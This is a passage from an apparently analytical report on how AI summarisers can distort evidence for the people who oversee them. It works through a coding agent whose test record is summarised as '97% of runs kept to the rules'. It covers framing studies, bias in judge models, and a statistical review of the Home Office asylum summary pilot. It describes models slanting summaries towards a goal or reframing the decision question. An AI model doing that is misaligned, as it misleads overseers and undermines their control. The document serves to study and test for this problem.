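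The rate for rewrites can't be used to estimate the rate for summaries, which could be lower or higher, because the tasks differ too much. Someone who asks a model to improve a post wants it to be more effective, and bolder claims can help with that, but someone who asks for a summary of 400 test runs has no reason to want the runs to sound bolder. The posts and essays also argue for one person's opinion, while a test record contains measurements and several people's views. A model can bias a summary of such a record through selection alone, without strengthening any sentence, and none of the rewriting measures would detect that.

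### Possible causes

The need to be short may cause some of these changes, but these figures don't isolate its effect. Alessa and colleagues' reviews averaged 2,180 tokens (words or pieces of words) and their interviews 1,166, so the reviews probably needed more compression. Yet five of the six models changed sentiment less often in the reviews. This is only weak evidence against compression as a cause, because reviews and interviews differ in many other ways. A better test would be to have one model summarize the same record in 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, and see at what length the question or the dissent disappears.

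The explanation based on position in the text has more support. All six models overweighted openings more often in the reviews, which were the longer texts, as one would expect if models lose track of what comes later. But customers may also put their verdict first. To settle whether a model is responding to a passage's content or its position, researchers could move the passage from the start of a record to the middle and have the model summarise both versions.

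Models may also have learned to write this way because people like it. Developers train models partly on human preferences, and *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) finds that this training changes a model's language in ways that standard quality measures miss. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' main study preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. When the researchers selected AI text that distorted the writer's stance less, users accepted it less often. This is worrying for oversight, because an organisation that picks its summariser by asking overseers which summaries they like could end up with the one that distorts more. However, neither study traces a particular change of frame to preference training.

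The opinions in a model's training data could matter too. Tsirtsis and colleagues prompted the models for statements on each topic and found a moderate correlation (0.41) between those statements and the direction of the bias in rewriting. Atheism was an exception: the models' statements were favourable to it, but their edits shifted posts against it. A model's stated opinion on giving coding agents write access would therefore be a poor predictor of how it summarises the evidence.

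Models may plausibly slant a summary to agree with the user, but this is hard to establish from these data. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the system prompt, the bias shifted in the expected direction, and a conservative enough viewpoint could turn the tilt in favour of abortion into a tilt against it. An overseer who writes "we're hoping to approve this today" might have a similar effect on a summary, but the study did not include a user who hoped for a particular answer.

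The clearest causal evidence is about the instructions a model is given. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt the "Explain this post" feature on the social network X, in which the AI model Grok adds context to a post, and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's statements supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. That guideline doesn't mention abortion, and users never see it. A line such as "focus on actionable results" in a summariser's prompt looks just as harmless, but it could lead the summariser to leave out a finding that the evidence is inconclusive.

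### The question itself

Set against the eight items in the coding agent's specification, these measurements leave large gaps.

| Item | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Criteria that AI-written peer reviews apply | The models judged papers and did not summarise evidence |
| Burden of proof | None | Any test of what readers take thin evidence to mean |
| Options | None | Any count of options lost or added |
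| Reference point for numbers | Share of numbers that survive a rewrite | Whether failures survive along with successes |
| Scope | Peters and Chin-Yee's broad generalisations | Records of AI behaviour |
| Certainty | Belem's work on rewriting, and Röttger and colleagues' confidence ratings | Summaries of evidence from several people |
| Who holds which view | None | Sources in which several people's views compete |
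| Dissent | None | The same |

The peer reviews are the closest example of AI changing the question being answered. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, each with one review that a detection program attributed to a person and one that it attributed to AI. The AI reviews scored papers one point higher on average. They focused less on whether a paper was clear and significant, and more on whether others could reproduce or scale up the work. A conference that wants to know whether a paper matters therefore gets an assessment of something else, and can't tell this from the higher score. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the detector makes some mistakes and another model sorted the reviews' criteria.

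Many of the tested models are also old. Eight of the twelve sentiment rates that Alessa and colleagues averaged come from GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 and Phi-3, which few organisations would now choose to summarise safety evidence. Abdulhai and colleagues tested the smaller, cheaper models in each model family. The most recent model in any of these studies is GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the nine that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested, and it still shifted opinions. Newer models don't reliably do better. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 changed the sentiment of interviews almost twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo did. An organisation that wants to know how often its own summariser changes the question will have to measure it.

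## Testing a summary against its source

An organisation could use any of four tests to find out how often its summariser changes the question. Researchers already apply two of them to AI-written summaries. The other two are proposals that adapt methods from linguistics and survey translation.

| Test | What the tester does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Question recovery | Asks people who have read only the summary which question it answers | Proposal |
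| Back-translation | Asks them to reconstruct the record's stance, certainty and options | Proposal for summaries, though survey translators have long used it |
| Paired-input test | Summarises two records that differ in one irrelevant respect and compares the summaries | Established as a test for bias |
| Frame classification | Has people or models label summaries as framed or not framed | In use for news, but still rough |

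### Question recovery

One established way of checking facts also uses questions. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), a language model generates roughly four yes-or-no questions from a summary, and a model then answers them from the article. An answer that differs from the summary's suggests a factual error. For the 97% summary, the questions might include "Did 97% of runs keep to the rules?", and the record would confirm every answer. Question recovery instead involves working out which question the summary as a whole answers.

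The idea comes from linguistics. Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, compares conversation to a game whose goal is to agree on how things are. A question sets out alternatives, and speakers choose among them by making assertions. Once the participants accept a question, it becomes the question under discussion, and a statement is relevant only if it addresses it. Fu (2025), in *A Survey of QUD Models for Discourse Processing*, repeats Roberts's example "Who did Mary invite?" If the only candidates are Alice and Grace, the question has four complete answers: both, only Alice, only Grace, or nobody. "Mary invited Alice" is a partial answer because it leaves Grace open.

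People often leave the question they are answering unstated and expect others to work it out. In speech, stress helps listeners do this. "MARY invited Alice" answers the question of who invited Alice, while "Mary invited ALICE" answers the question of whom Mary invited. The reader of a written summary has only its wording and order. Roberts adds that if a speaker takes a question for granted and nobody objects, everyone carries on as if they had already agreed on it. An overseer who reads "no sufficient reason to refuse access" could easily accept its implied question in the same way.

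Linguists have traditionally worked backwards from a text to the question that makes it coherent, as *Do we need to answer that question?* (2026) notes. A tester can do this with a summary and compare the result with the question in the overseer's specification. Comparing the wording isn't enough, because people can word one question in many ways. For an overseer, two questions are the same if they lead to the same decision whatever the evidence shows:

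| What the evidence shows | "Has it been shown that access is safe?" | "Is there sufficient reason to refuse access?" |
|---|---|---|
| Access is safe | Yes, so grant it | No, so grant it |
| Access is unsafe | No, so refuse it | Yes, so refuse it |
| Neither | No, so refuse it | No, so grant it |

The two questions differ only in the last row, which is where the coding agent's long tasks belong.

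The test could run as follows:

1. Give the summary to several people who have seen neither the record nor the specification.
2. Ask them to write down the decision it is meant to support, as a question, and to say what should happen if the evidence is inconclusive.
3. Have someone who doesn't know which summary they read fill in a column of the table for each answer. If any row leads to a different decision from the specified question, that is a mismatch.
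4. Do the same with a summary that definitely fits the specification, to see how many mismatches come from ordinary differences between readers.

Nobody has run this test on the two summaries of the coding agent, but the likely results are easy to guess. Readers of the question-first summary would mostly copy its opening sentence. Some might still say that inconclusive evidence calls for more testing, because the summary leaves out who has to prove what. Readers of the 97% summary would probably write "How well did the agent keep to the rules?" or "Is there any reason to refuse it access?" Answering the first question doesn't settle a decision, and answering the second leads to the wrong decision when the evidence is thin.

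A summariser could pass the test just by printing the overseers' question above the 97% summary. The tester can catch this by removing any sentence that states the question and running the test again with new readers. If they now recover a different question, the evidence in the summary doesn't fit the question at the top. Some readers of the question-first summary might also recover a different question on this second run, since little in its remaining sentences indicates that safety has to be shown.

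Question recovery does not catch a summary that addresses the right question but leaves out half the evidence. Its results are also noisy. In a study Fu reports, two trained annotators reconstructed the questions behind an interview, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One odd answer from one reader is therefore weak evidence, and the tester needs the comparison in step 4.

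Using a model as the reader would be cheaper, but it can introduce errors of its own. In *QUDEVAL*, Wu, Mangla and colleagues (2023) had linguistics students rate questions that models and people had written for sentences in news articles. The sentence directly answered GPT-4's question 91% of the time, compared with 71% for questions written by crowd workers. But 34% of GPT-4's questions contained an idea that appeared only in the answer, compared with 11% of the crowd workers' questions. For example, "What is missing in the report?" is a strange question before anyone has said that something is missing. A model that reads the 97% summary might similarly produce the question "Why is there no sufficient reason to refuse access?", which treats the conclusion as settled. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, but a tester should check a few dozen of their questions against people's before relying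 on the models.

Scoring the match automatically is no easier. *QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares two texts by testing whether each one answers the other's questions. This method scored 0.38 out of 1 for agreement with human judgements, while comparing embeddings scored 0.29. Neither score is high, partly because the task is hard for people too. When two annotators picked out the sentences that answered a question, their choices overlapped by only 45%. A person can do the comparison in a minute or two when the summary has four sentences and the table has three rows.

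### Back-translation

Survey researchers often check a translated questionnaire by back-translation, in which a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates it back. A tester could similarly ask a reader to reconstruct parts of the record from a summary. Four sentences can't hold all the details of 400 test runs, so the reader fills in a short form covering only the items that matter for the decision, and someone else fills in the same form from the record.

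Here is how three entries might look for the coding agent:

| Item | From the record | From the question-first summary | From the 97% summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance of the reviewers | Three would grant access, one would refuse | Three would grant access, one would not | Three see no sufficient reason to refuse. The fourth is unclear. |
| Certainty about long tasks | Between under 2% and about 20% of violations could get through | The same range, if the reader works it out from 3 in 40 | Cannot tell |
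| Options | Grant, refuse, or grant for short tasks only | Grant or refuse | Grant or refuse |

A summary fails on an entry if the reader can't fill it in or fills it in differently from the record. The 97% summary fails on all three entries, and the question-first summary fails on the options. Question recovery might not have caught the failure on the options, because a reader can identify the question correctly without knowing that access for short tasks was possible.

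*Does This Summary Answer My Question?* (2024) describes the closest existing method. Llama 3 first answers a question from the source, such as what one participant in a meeting thought about computing resources. The researchers then replace the source with the summary and calculate the probability the model assigns to the same answer. If the summary has lost the participant's opinion, the probability should fall. This produces a score without human readers, but somebody still has to choose the questions, and the score is only as reliable as the model's first answer.

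A well-known weakness of back-translation is that both translators can make the same mistake. Suppose a survey asks about people's "actual income" and the first translator writes "ingreso actual", which means "current income" in Spanish. If the second translator also confuses the two words, the phrase comes back as "actual income" and matches the original, even though Spanish respondents are answering a different question. A skilled second translator can also hide an error by guessing what a clumsy phrase was meant to say and correcting it.

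Both problems are likely to be worse with language models. A model that treats "no sufficient reason to refuse" as a normal way of saying "approve" will write the first phrase in the summary and then read it back as approval. A model is also good at guessing what test reports usually contain. It might fill in "the developers have to show that the agent is safe" because most companies have such a rule, even though it isn't in the summary. The tester can reduce the guessing by requiring a quotation from the summary for every entry, or "cannot tell" where there is none.

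Using a different company's model for the reconstruction should help somewhat, but the two models may not be independent. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral write statements on 24 contested topics and rate their agreement with each one. When the models didn't know who had written a statement, their average agreement with each other's statements was above 90%. For an important summary, at least one of the readers should be a person.

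Back-translation also misses emphasis, because someone filling in a form reads more carefully than an overseer with thirty requests to get through. The 97% summary would pass the test for certainty even if it gave the number of long tasks only in its last sentence, which a hurried overseer might never reach.

### The paired-input test

In a paired-input test, the tester changes one detail of a record that should make no difference, summarises both versions and compares the summaries. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with the care records of older people in London. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, although it is unclear which ones.

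Rickman started with social workers' descriptions of people's needs, each between 200 and 500 words long, and left out any that wouldn't make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and then rewrote each description with the opposite gender. A program checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and, apart from words like "man" and "woman", the same number of words in each sentence. That left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions of every record at six maximum lengths:

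617 records × 2 genders × 4 models × 6 lengths = 29,616 summaries

(LSE's press release calls these 29,616 pairs, but there were half that many pairs.)

Since the paired records differed only in gender, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the summariser. Google's Gemma produced the most differences:

| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
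| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The word "text" is so common because Gemma often began summaries with phrases like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs". It did this more often for women and tended to describe men directly. The overall gaps in health terms are small, about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but some pairs of summaries would give a social worker very different impressions. From the same record, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", and a woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations.

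Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in its words, themes or sentiment on these records, but that result may not carry over to other material. Rickman mentions a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised content from Wikipedia.

A faithfulness check would have found very little wrong with Gemma's summaries. Rickman checked all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases where a term appeared in the summary but not in the original record. Gemma's errors were mostly omissions or vague descriptions of women's conditions. In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that the woman had "subsequent health complications".

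Before measuring the summaries, Rickman tested three sentiment-scoring programs on the original paired records, which should have received the same scores for men and women. One program, based on a model called DistilBERT, gave the men's and women's records significantly different scores. Rickman rejected it because it would have shown gender bias even if the summariser had none. The other two, Regard and SiEBERT, passed this check, but their scores on the summaries had a correlation of only 0.09, and they gave opposite results on whether longer summaries were more positive or more negative.

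Regard and SiEBERT both scored Gemma's summaries as more negative about men. The more negative summary probably helps the person it describes, because councils allocate care according to need. A tester who looked only at sentiment might have concluded that Gemma was unfair to men.

Paired inputs can also differ in something other than gender. A tester could move the dissenting review of the coding agent from the end of the record to the beginning, or replace the name of the company that built the agent. A model's summaries vary between runs, so the tester should have the model summarise each version many times. If the dissent appears in 19 of 20 summaries of one version and 11 of 20 of the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

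The test misses anything the summariser does to both versions. If Gemma had also turned every man's delirium into "health complications", the gender gap would have disappeared, but the summaries would have been worse. A model that always writes the 97% summary, whatever the company's name, also passes. Rickman's study also doesn't show whether social workers would have given women less care after reading these summaries.

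### Changing the instructions instead of the record

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, compared pairs of summaries based on the same evidence but written under different instructions. They wrote 160 decision scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a choice and three against it. A model summarised the facts once under neutral instructions and once in a role at an institution with a goal, such as an enrolment specialist for a health plan whose programme aims to enrol more families. They did not tell the model to hide or soften anything.

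Across 12 model configurations, the goal barely changed which facts appeared. The summaries included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts under neutral instructions and 98.5% with a goal. But with a goal, all 12 described the facts in terms more favourable to the institution, and 11 placed favourable facts significantly earlier. On average, the chance that a given favourable fact came before a given unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points. In the health plan example, a yearly limit of $8,900 on a family's costs became "just $8,900", and the lack of ordinary cover outside the plan's network appeared under the heading "Emergency safety net".

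The researchers also checked whether readers noticed the distortion. Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries with the full list of facts, without knowing which instructions had produced which summary. The summary written with a goal was judged to give a more favourable impression than the facts warranted in 56% of judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, compared with 14% on the 25 pairs with the lowest. This suggests that the scores reflect something readers can see, although two annotators and 50 pairs are too few to show what any particular score means.

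Organisations can run this version of the test with little effort because they don't have to edit any records. They could summarise the coding agent's tests with and without the line "We're hoping to approve this today" and check whether the violations appear lower in the summary when the line is included.

### Frame classification

The most direct test is to check whether a summary is framed. Pastorino and Moosavi did this for 15,499 single-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems, from small older models such as BART to GPT-4. They counted a summary as framed if it put an identifiable interpretation on the article, for instance by assigning blame or using evaluative words. They had three OpenAI models label each summary and used the label that at least two of them chose.

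An expert in linguistics then labelled 320 of the summaries, discussing uncertain cases with a second expert. Agreement between the jury and the experts was 0.62, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the jury had labelled framed and in 16.3% of those it had labelled not framed.

Pastorino and Moosavi use these two percentages to correct the jury's results. If the jury flags a share *p* of a system's summaries, the estimated share that is really framed is:

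0.778 × p + 0.163 × (1 − p) = 0.163 + 0.615 × p

If the jury flags 40% of the summaries, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.778 + 0.6 × 0.163, or about 41%. The correction makes little difference here because the jury's false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, but it matters more towards the extremes. The estimate is 16.3% if the jury flags nothing and 77.8% if it flags everything, so no system can score outside that range. The correction also shrinks differences, so two systems whose flagged shares are 10 points apart end up about 6 points apart.

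This is reasonable for summaries like the 320 that the experts labelled, but the two percentages depend on how common framing is. Suppose the jury flagged 40% of those 320 summaries. The percentages would then imply that it catches about 76% of framed summaries and wrongly flags about 15% of the others. Now suppose an organisation uses the same jury on its own safety summaries, of which only 5% are framed:

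- The jury flags 0.05 × 0.76 + 0.95 × 0.15, or about 18% of them.
- Only about 21% of the flagged summaries are really framed, well below 77.8%.
- The formula nevertheless gives 0.163 + 0.615 × 0.18, or about 27%, which is more than five times the true figure.

The jury's error rates could change as well, because a log of test runs doesn't read much like a BBC article. An organisation that wants to use this method should have people label a few hundred of its own summaries and calculate new percentages from the labels.

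Even on news, framing isn't always a fault. By the same method, about 53% of the human-written summaries of political news and 31% of those about health and science were framed. Many of the larger models exceeded both figures. Models given extra training on these BBC summaries framed less often than the same models without it. A tester would therefore look for a rate well above what careful people produce from the same material.

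Frame classification should catch loaded words and unsupported blame, but it can't show whether the summary changed the source's frame, because the label describes the summary alone. A faithful summary of a campaigner's article might be labeled as framed. "One reviewer did not support write access" would probably pass, even if the reviewer had called access reckless. A yes-or-no label also doesn't identify which frame a summary has, so it can't be used to detect a summary that answers the wrong question in neutral language.

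### Framing bias in model judges

All four tests take much less human work if a language model does the judging, but the wording of the judge's instructions can change its verdict. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge the same texts twice, once with a question and once with its negation, such as whether a response is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A model that answers yes to both or no to both has contradicted itself.

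Every model contradicted itself some of the time. The most consistent, GPT-5-mini, did so in 5.7% of cases on average across four tasks, and the worst, a very small Llama model, in 66%. GPT-4o, which Pastorino and Moosavi used in their jury, did so in 7.6%. Llama models tended to answer yes, and OpenAI models tended to answer no. A judge that tends to answer yes will pass too many summaries if asked "Does this summary keep the overseer's question?" and flag too many if asked "Does this summary change the overseer's question?"

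Assumptions in a question can also skew a model's answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models on questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics that assumed either a right or a wrong answer. Some models with good average accuracy had almost no robustness to these changes in framing. "How does this summary mislead the overseer?" is therefore a poor question to ask a judge, because it assumes that the summary is misleading.

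Information about a text's source can affect a model's judgement more than the text's content does. In Germani and Spitale's study, all four models agreed less with the same statements when they were told that a person from China had written them. DeepSeek's model gave 85% agreement to one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seeing earlier scores can also shift the scores a judge model gives. A tester should hide both the author and any previous verdict from the judge.

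An LLM judge's design affects some ratings more than others. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 120 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale. On a seven-point scale, pairs of judges differed by an average of only 0.09 points on sentiment and 0.22 on toxicity. Changing a single design choice moved the result by more than 0.2 points in 3% of cases for sentiment but 28% for toxicity. Judging whether a summary has changed the burden of proof is probably harder than either, so those judgements may be less stable than ratings of sentiment.

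Judge models seem more reliable for comparisons than for absolute rates, because each tends to rate high or low in its own way. When Giannouris and colleagues replaced their framing judge, Qwen3-8B, with Llama-3.1-70B, the measured effect of giving a summariser a goal rose from 0.185 to 0.294 for Qwen's summaries and from 0.234 to 0.315 for those of a smaller Llama model. The shift was towards the institution with both judges. An organisation that compares this month's summaries with last month's should therefore use the same judge for both, and it should be cautious about a figure such as "12% of summaries changed the question" if it comes from only one judge.

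Before using a judge, a tester can give it summaries for which the right answer is known, much as Rickman did with the sentiment programs. The two summaries of the coding agent would make a good first pair. The tester asks whether each one keeps the overseers' question, then whether each one changes it, and repeats this with the order reversed. A judge that gives contradictory answers, or can't tell the two summaries apart, isn't ready to check other summaries.

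## Testing whether overseers decide differently

Question recovery and paired inputs can show that a summary has changed the frame, but not whether the change affects anyone's decision. To find that out, an organisation needs a reader test, an experiment that compares the decisions of people who read the summary with those of people who read the source record.

### Setting up the test

For coding agents, a tester could collect 60 past requests for permissions, each with its test record. The organisation's usual model writes an ordinary summary of each record. The tester then writes a second summary of about the same length, which contains only true statements but deliberately changes the question, as the 97% summary does. Overseers with similar experience decide the requests. Each overseer sees a request only once, with one of its two summaries chosen at random.

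The tester records each decision, the overseer's confidence from 0 to 100, and whether the overseer asked for more evidence. The requests shown to overseers should look the way they normally do, because printing the overseers' question above every version would partly repair the reframed summary and make it look less harmful than it is.

| Comparison | What a difference in decisions would mean |
|---|---|
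| Source record and ordinary summary | The summary changes decisions, through its frame, its omissions or simply its length |
| Ordinary summary and reframed summary | The frame and the choice of facts change decisions, since the length is about the same |
| Source record and reframed summary | How far a badly framed summary can move overseers |

The reframed summary also helps check whether the test can detect the effects of framing. If overseers decide the same way after reading the 97% summary as after reading the record, they may be immune to framing, or the test may be too small or its cases too easy to reveal an effect. Since either explanation is possible, a similar result for the ordinary summary is not reassuring. For decisions about people, such as asylum claims, the tester should use closed or invented cases, because nobody should have a real claim decided from a deliberately slanted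 summary.

Approval rates can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose overseers who read the record approve 50 of 100 requests, and those who read the summary also approve 50, but ten requests change from approval to refusal and ten from refusal to approval. The rates match although a fifth of the decisions changed. The tester can find these changes by having several people decide each request from each version. Record readers will also disagree among themselves, so the tester needs to measure how much more often a summary reader disagrees with a record reader than two record readers disagree with each other.

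### Cases with a known answer

If summary readers approve fewer requests than record readers, the tester still doesn't know which group decided better. A record of 400 test runs is tiring to read, and someone who reads all of it might miss the 3 violations that got through. Both groups could also make the same wrong decision.

Some requests therefore need a known right answer. The tester can take a rule the overseers have adopted, such as "Refuse access for long tasks if violations got through in more than 2% of them", and edit the records so that some clearly break the rule and others clearly satisfy it. In some of these cases, the summary should suggest the wrong decision. If it suggests the right one in 75% of cases, an overseer who always follows it scores 75% overall but 0% on the misleading cases, so the tester should score those cases separately.

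In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), each with two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and gave a second estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a third. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

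Participants with this guidance got 73% right and those without it got 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. The guidance was mediocre. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants grew more confident during their research, even in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. The research helped somewhat, since participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, but the average result overstates the benefit. Without the guidance, the odds that participants gave to the correct answer roughly doubled during the research, as one would expect when people grow more confident in a source that is right three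 times out of four.

An overseer who reads the 97% summary and then opens the record is in a similar position. Anyone who looks for runs that kept to the rules will find 388. A tester who only counts requests for more evidence would record this search as careful behaviour. It is better to ask the overseer to decide before opening the record and again afterwards, and see whether the wrong decisions change.

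Overseers who know coding agents well may do better than freelancers answering questions about surgery. Every participant also saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have researched the questions without it.

### Asking readers whether the summary influenced them

People can describe a sensible process and still have been misled, so asking overseers whether a summary influenced them is not a reliable substitute for testing their decisions, though it would be much easier. One of Recchia and colleagues' participants, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, said that the "AI answer aligned with my research". Others found nothing that contradicted the answer and concluded that it was right. These accounts may well be honest, but people can't report how a fact they never saw would have affected their decision.

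A reader test can check overseers' reports that the summary didn't affect them. If these overseers still approve more requests after reading the reframed version, some of them are mistaken, even if the tester can't tell which ones.

### The Home Office pilot

In 2024 the UK Home Office ran something close to a reader test. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives these numbers for two eight-week phases in two decision-making units:

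| Group | May to June | September to October | Cases logged in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With summaries | 60 officials | 45 officials | 334 |
| Without summaries | 15 officials | 15 officials | 95 |

Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. All the timings were self-reported. Some interviewees saved little time because the summaries had no references to the transcript, so they had to search for each passage. The designers left the references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

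The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions from each group. A similar share passed in both, and none of the reasons given for a failure involved the tool. The report's key findings state that the tools "did not appear to" affect decision quality. Its conclusion drops the hedge and states that the summary tool "did not impact on decision quality", much as the Iraq white paper dropped "we judge".

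The pilot has several weaknesses as a reader test. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, and it doesn't say that it assigned officials or cases to the groups at random. If the officials with summaries already read faster or had simpler cases, part of the time saving would not be due to the tool. The pilot also didn't include a reframed summary, so it could not show whether its quality check would have detected the effects of reframing.

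Specialists also read every summary before officials used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. This was a sensible way to protect claimants, but it means the pilot provides almost no evidence about what officials do with a summary that omits something important.

To look for over-reliance, the Home Office interviewed 11 users. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. Even if all of them were right about themselves, and were a random sample of users, 11 people out of 11 would be compatible with as many as 24% of users being influenced. (If the true share were 24%, the chance of interviewing 11 people in a row from the other 76% would be 0.76¹¹, or about 5%.)

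The interviewees also said that the tool couldn't influence them, because it doesn't replace any stage of the process. Yet users told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory and orientated them to the basis of the claim. Deciding what a claim is based on is a large part of framing it. If a claimant spoke about both a political threat and a family feud, and the summary opened with the feud, an official could read the whole transcript afterwards and still see the case as being about the feud.

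### What 334 and 95 cases can detect

The Home Office could have compared how often each group granted asylum. Power is the probability that a study will find a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest difference that a comparison can detect with 80% power is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

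Here p is the share of claims granted, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With outcomes near 50% and independent cases:

2.80 × √[0.25 × (1/334 + 1/95)] ≈ 2.80 × 0.058 ≈ 0.16

So if officials without summaries granted half of all claims, the pilot had a good chance of detecting a difference only if officials with summaries granted about 66% or more, or about 34% or less. It would have detected a true difference of 5 points only about one time in seven.

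The 16 points are mostly due to the small comparison group. Even an unlimited number of cases with summaries would have reduced the figure only to about 14, while splitting the same 429 cases evenly between the two groups would have reduced it to 13.5.

The detectable difference was probably larger, because cases decided by the same official aren't independent. A strict official will be strict about all of them. Officials logged about three cases each per phase, so a correlation of 0.1 between one official's cases would multiply the variance by about 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.2 and raise the detectable difference to nearly 18 points.

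The quality comparison was probably weaker still. The Home Office doesn't give the number of decisions it reviewed, and its method of measuring quality is unreliable. John Tuckett, the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined that method in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026). His inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 met the quality standard, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers also checked assessments by the specialists who mark decisions, and found only 38% of them satisfactory. The share was even lower the year before, which included the pilot.

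Random marking errors make the measured gap smaller than the true one. If markers wrongly pass 20% of bad decisions and wrongly fail 20% of good ones, a true gap of 16 points shrinks to 16 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2), or about 10 points. A study with this sample size would probably miss a gap that small.

Tuckett also shows why agreement with officials who read the full record is a poor standard of correctness. In 2025 a Home Office team reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum and concluded that 37 of them contained too little evidence to support a decision. This was one small exercise, but if it is at all typical, a summary that changed some of those decisions might have improved them, and a test without known answers would still count the changes against the summary.

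### How to show that a summary makes no difference

A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Even if both groups in the pilot had granted the same share of claims, the 90% interval for the difference would have run from about −10 to +10 percentage points, so the result would have been compatible with one extra refusal in every ten claims.

To show equivalence, the tester chooses a margin before the study starts, such as 5 points, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% interval lies within it. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a difference of +5 points or more and the other ruling out −5 or less. Both have to succeed, so each needs about a 90% chance of success for the pair to reach 80%. If the true difference is zero and outcomes are near 50%, each group needs:

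2 × 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,700 decisions

If the summary actually shifts decisions by 2 points, which is still within the margin, the required number of decisions doubles to about 3,400 per group. A 2-point margin with no true difference requires about 10,700. Lopsided outcomes require fewer. If overseers approve 90% of requests, about 620 decisions per group are enough for a 5-point margin, but a 5-point change is then more serious because it could raise refusals from 10% to 15% of requests.

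These numbers are far beyond most research teams but not beyond a government department. The Home Office processed an estimated 70,000 asylum cases between April and July 2026, so randomly assigning 3,400 would have involved about 5% of them. Withholding summaries in half of those 3,400 would have taken officials about 650 more hours, if the pilot's estimate of 23 minutes saved per case is right. Choosing the equivalence margin is harder, because a 5-point difference across 70,000 cases amounts to 3,500 people, and a minister might not want to defend treating that as equivalent.

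Smaller organisations can have each overseer decide many cases. Recchia and colleagues calculated in advance that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give 90% power to detect an improvement of about 8 points. Their published averages imply a 90% interval of roughly −3 to +1 points for the effect of the guidance, so they could have claimed that its effect on those 48 questions was smaller than 5 points. The same number of people answering one question each could have shown very little. The result is specific to those questions, so a tester who wants to know about requests in general needs many requests as well as many decisions.

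A test of whether overseers decide differently should allow for an inconclusive result. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) is about models choosing between a safe option and a gamble, but its way of reporting results would also suit tests of overseers. The models could open up to four cards of extra information before choosing. Across 18 combinations of model and card limit, the wording still swayed the choice in 10, the effect fell within a 10-point threshold in 2, and the result was inconclusive in 6. A conventional report might have described those 6 as showing "no significant effect".

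### The tool in use

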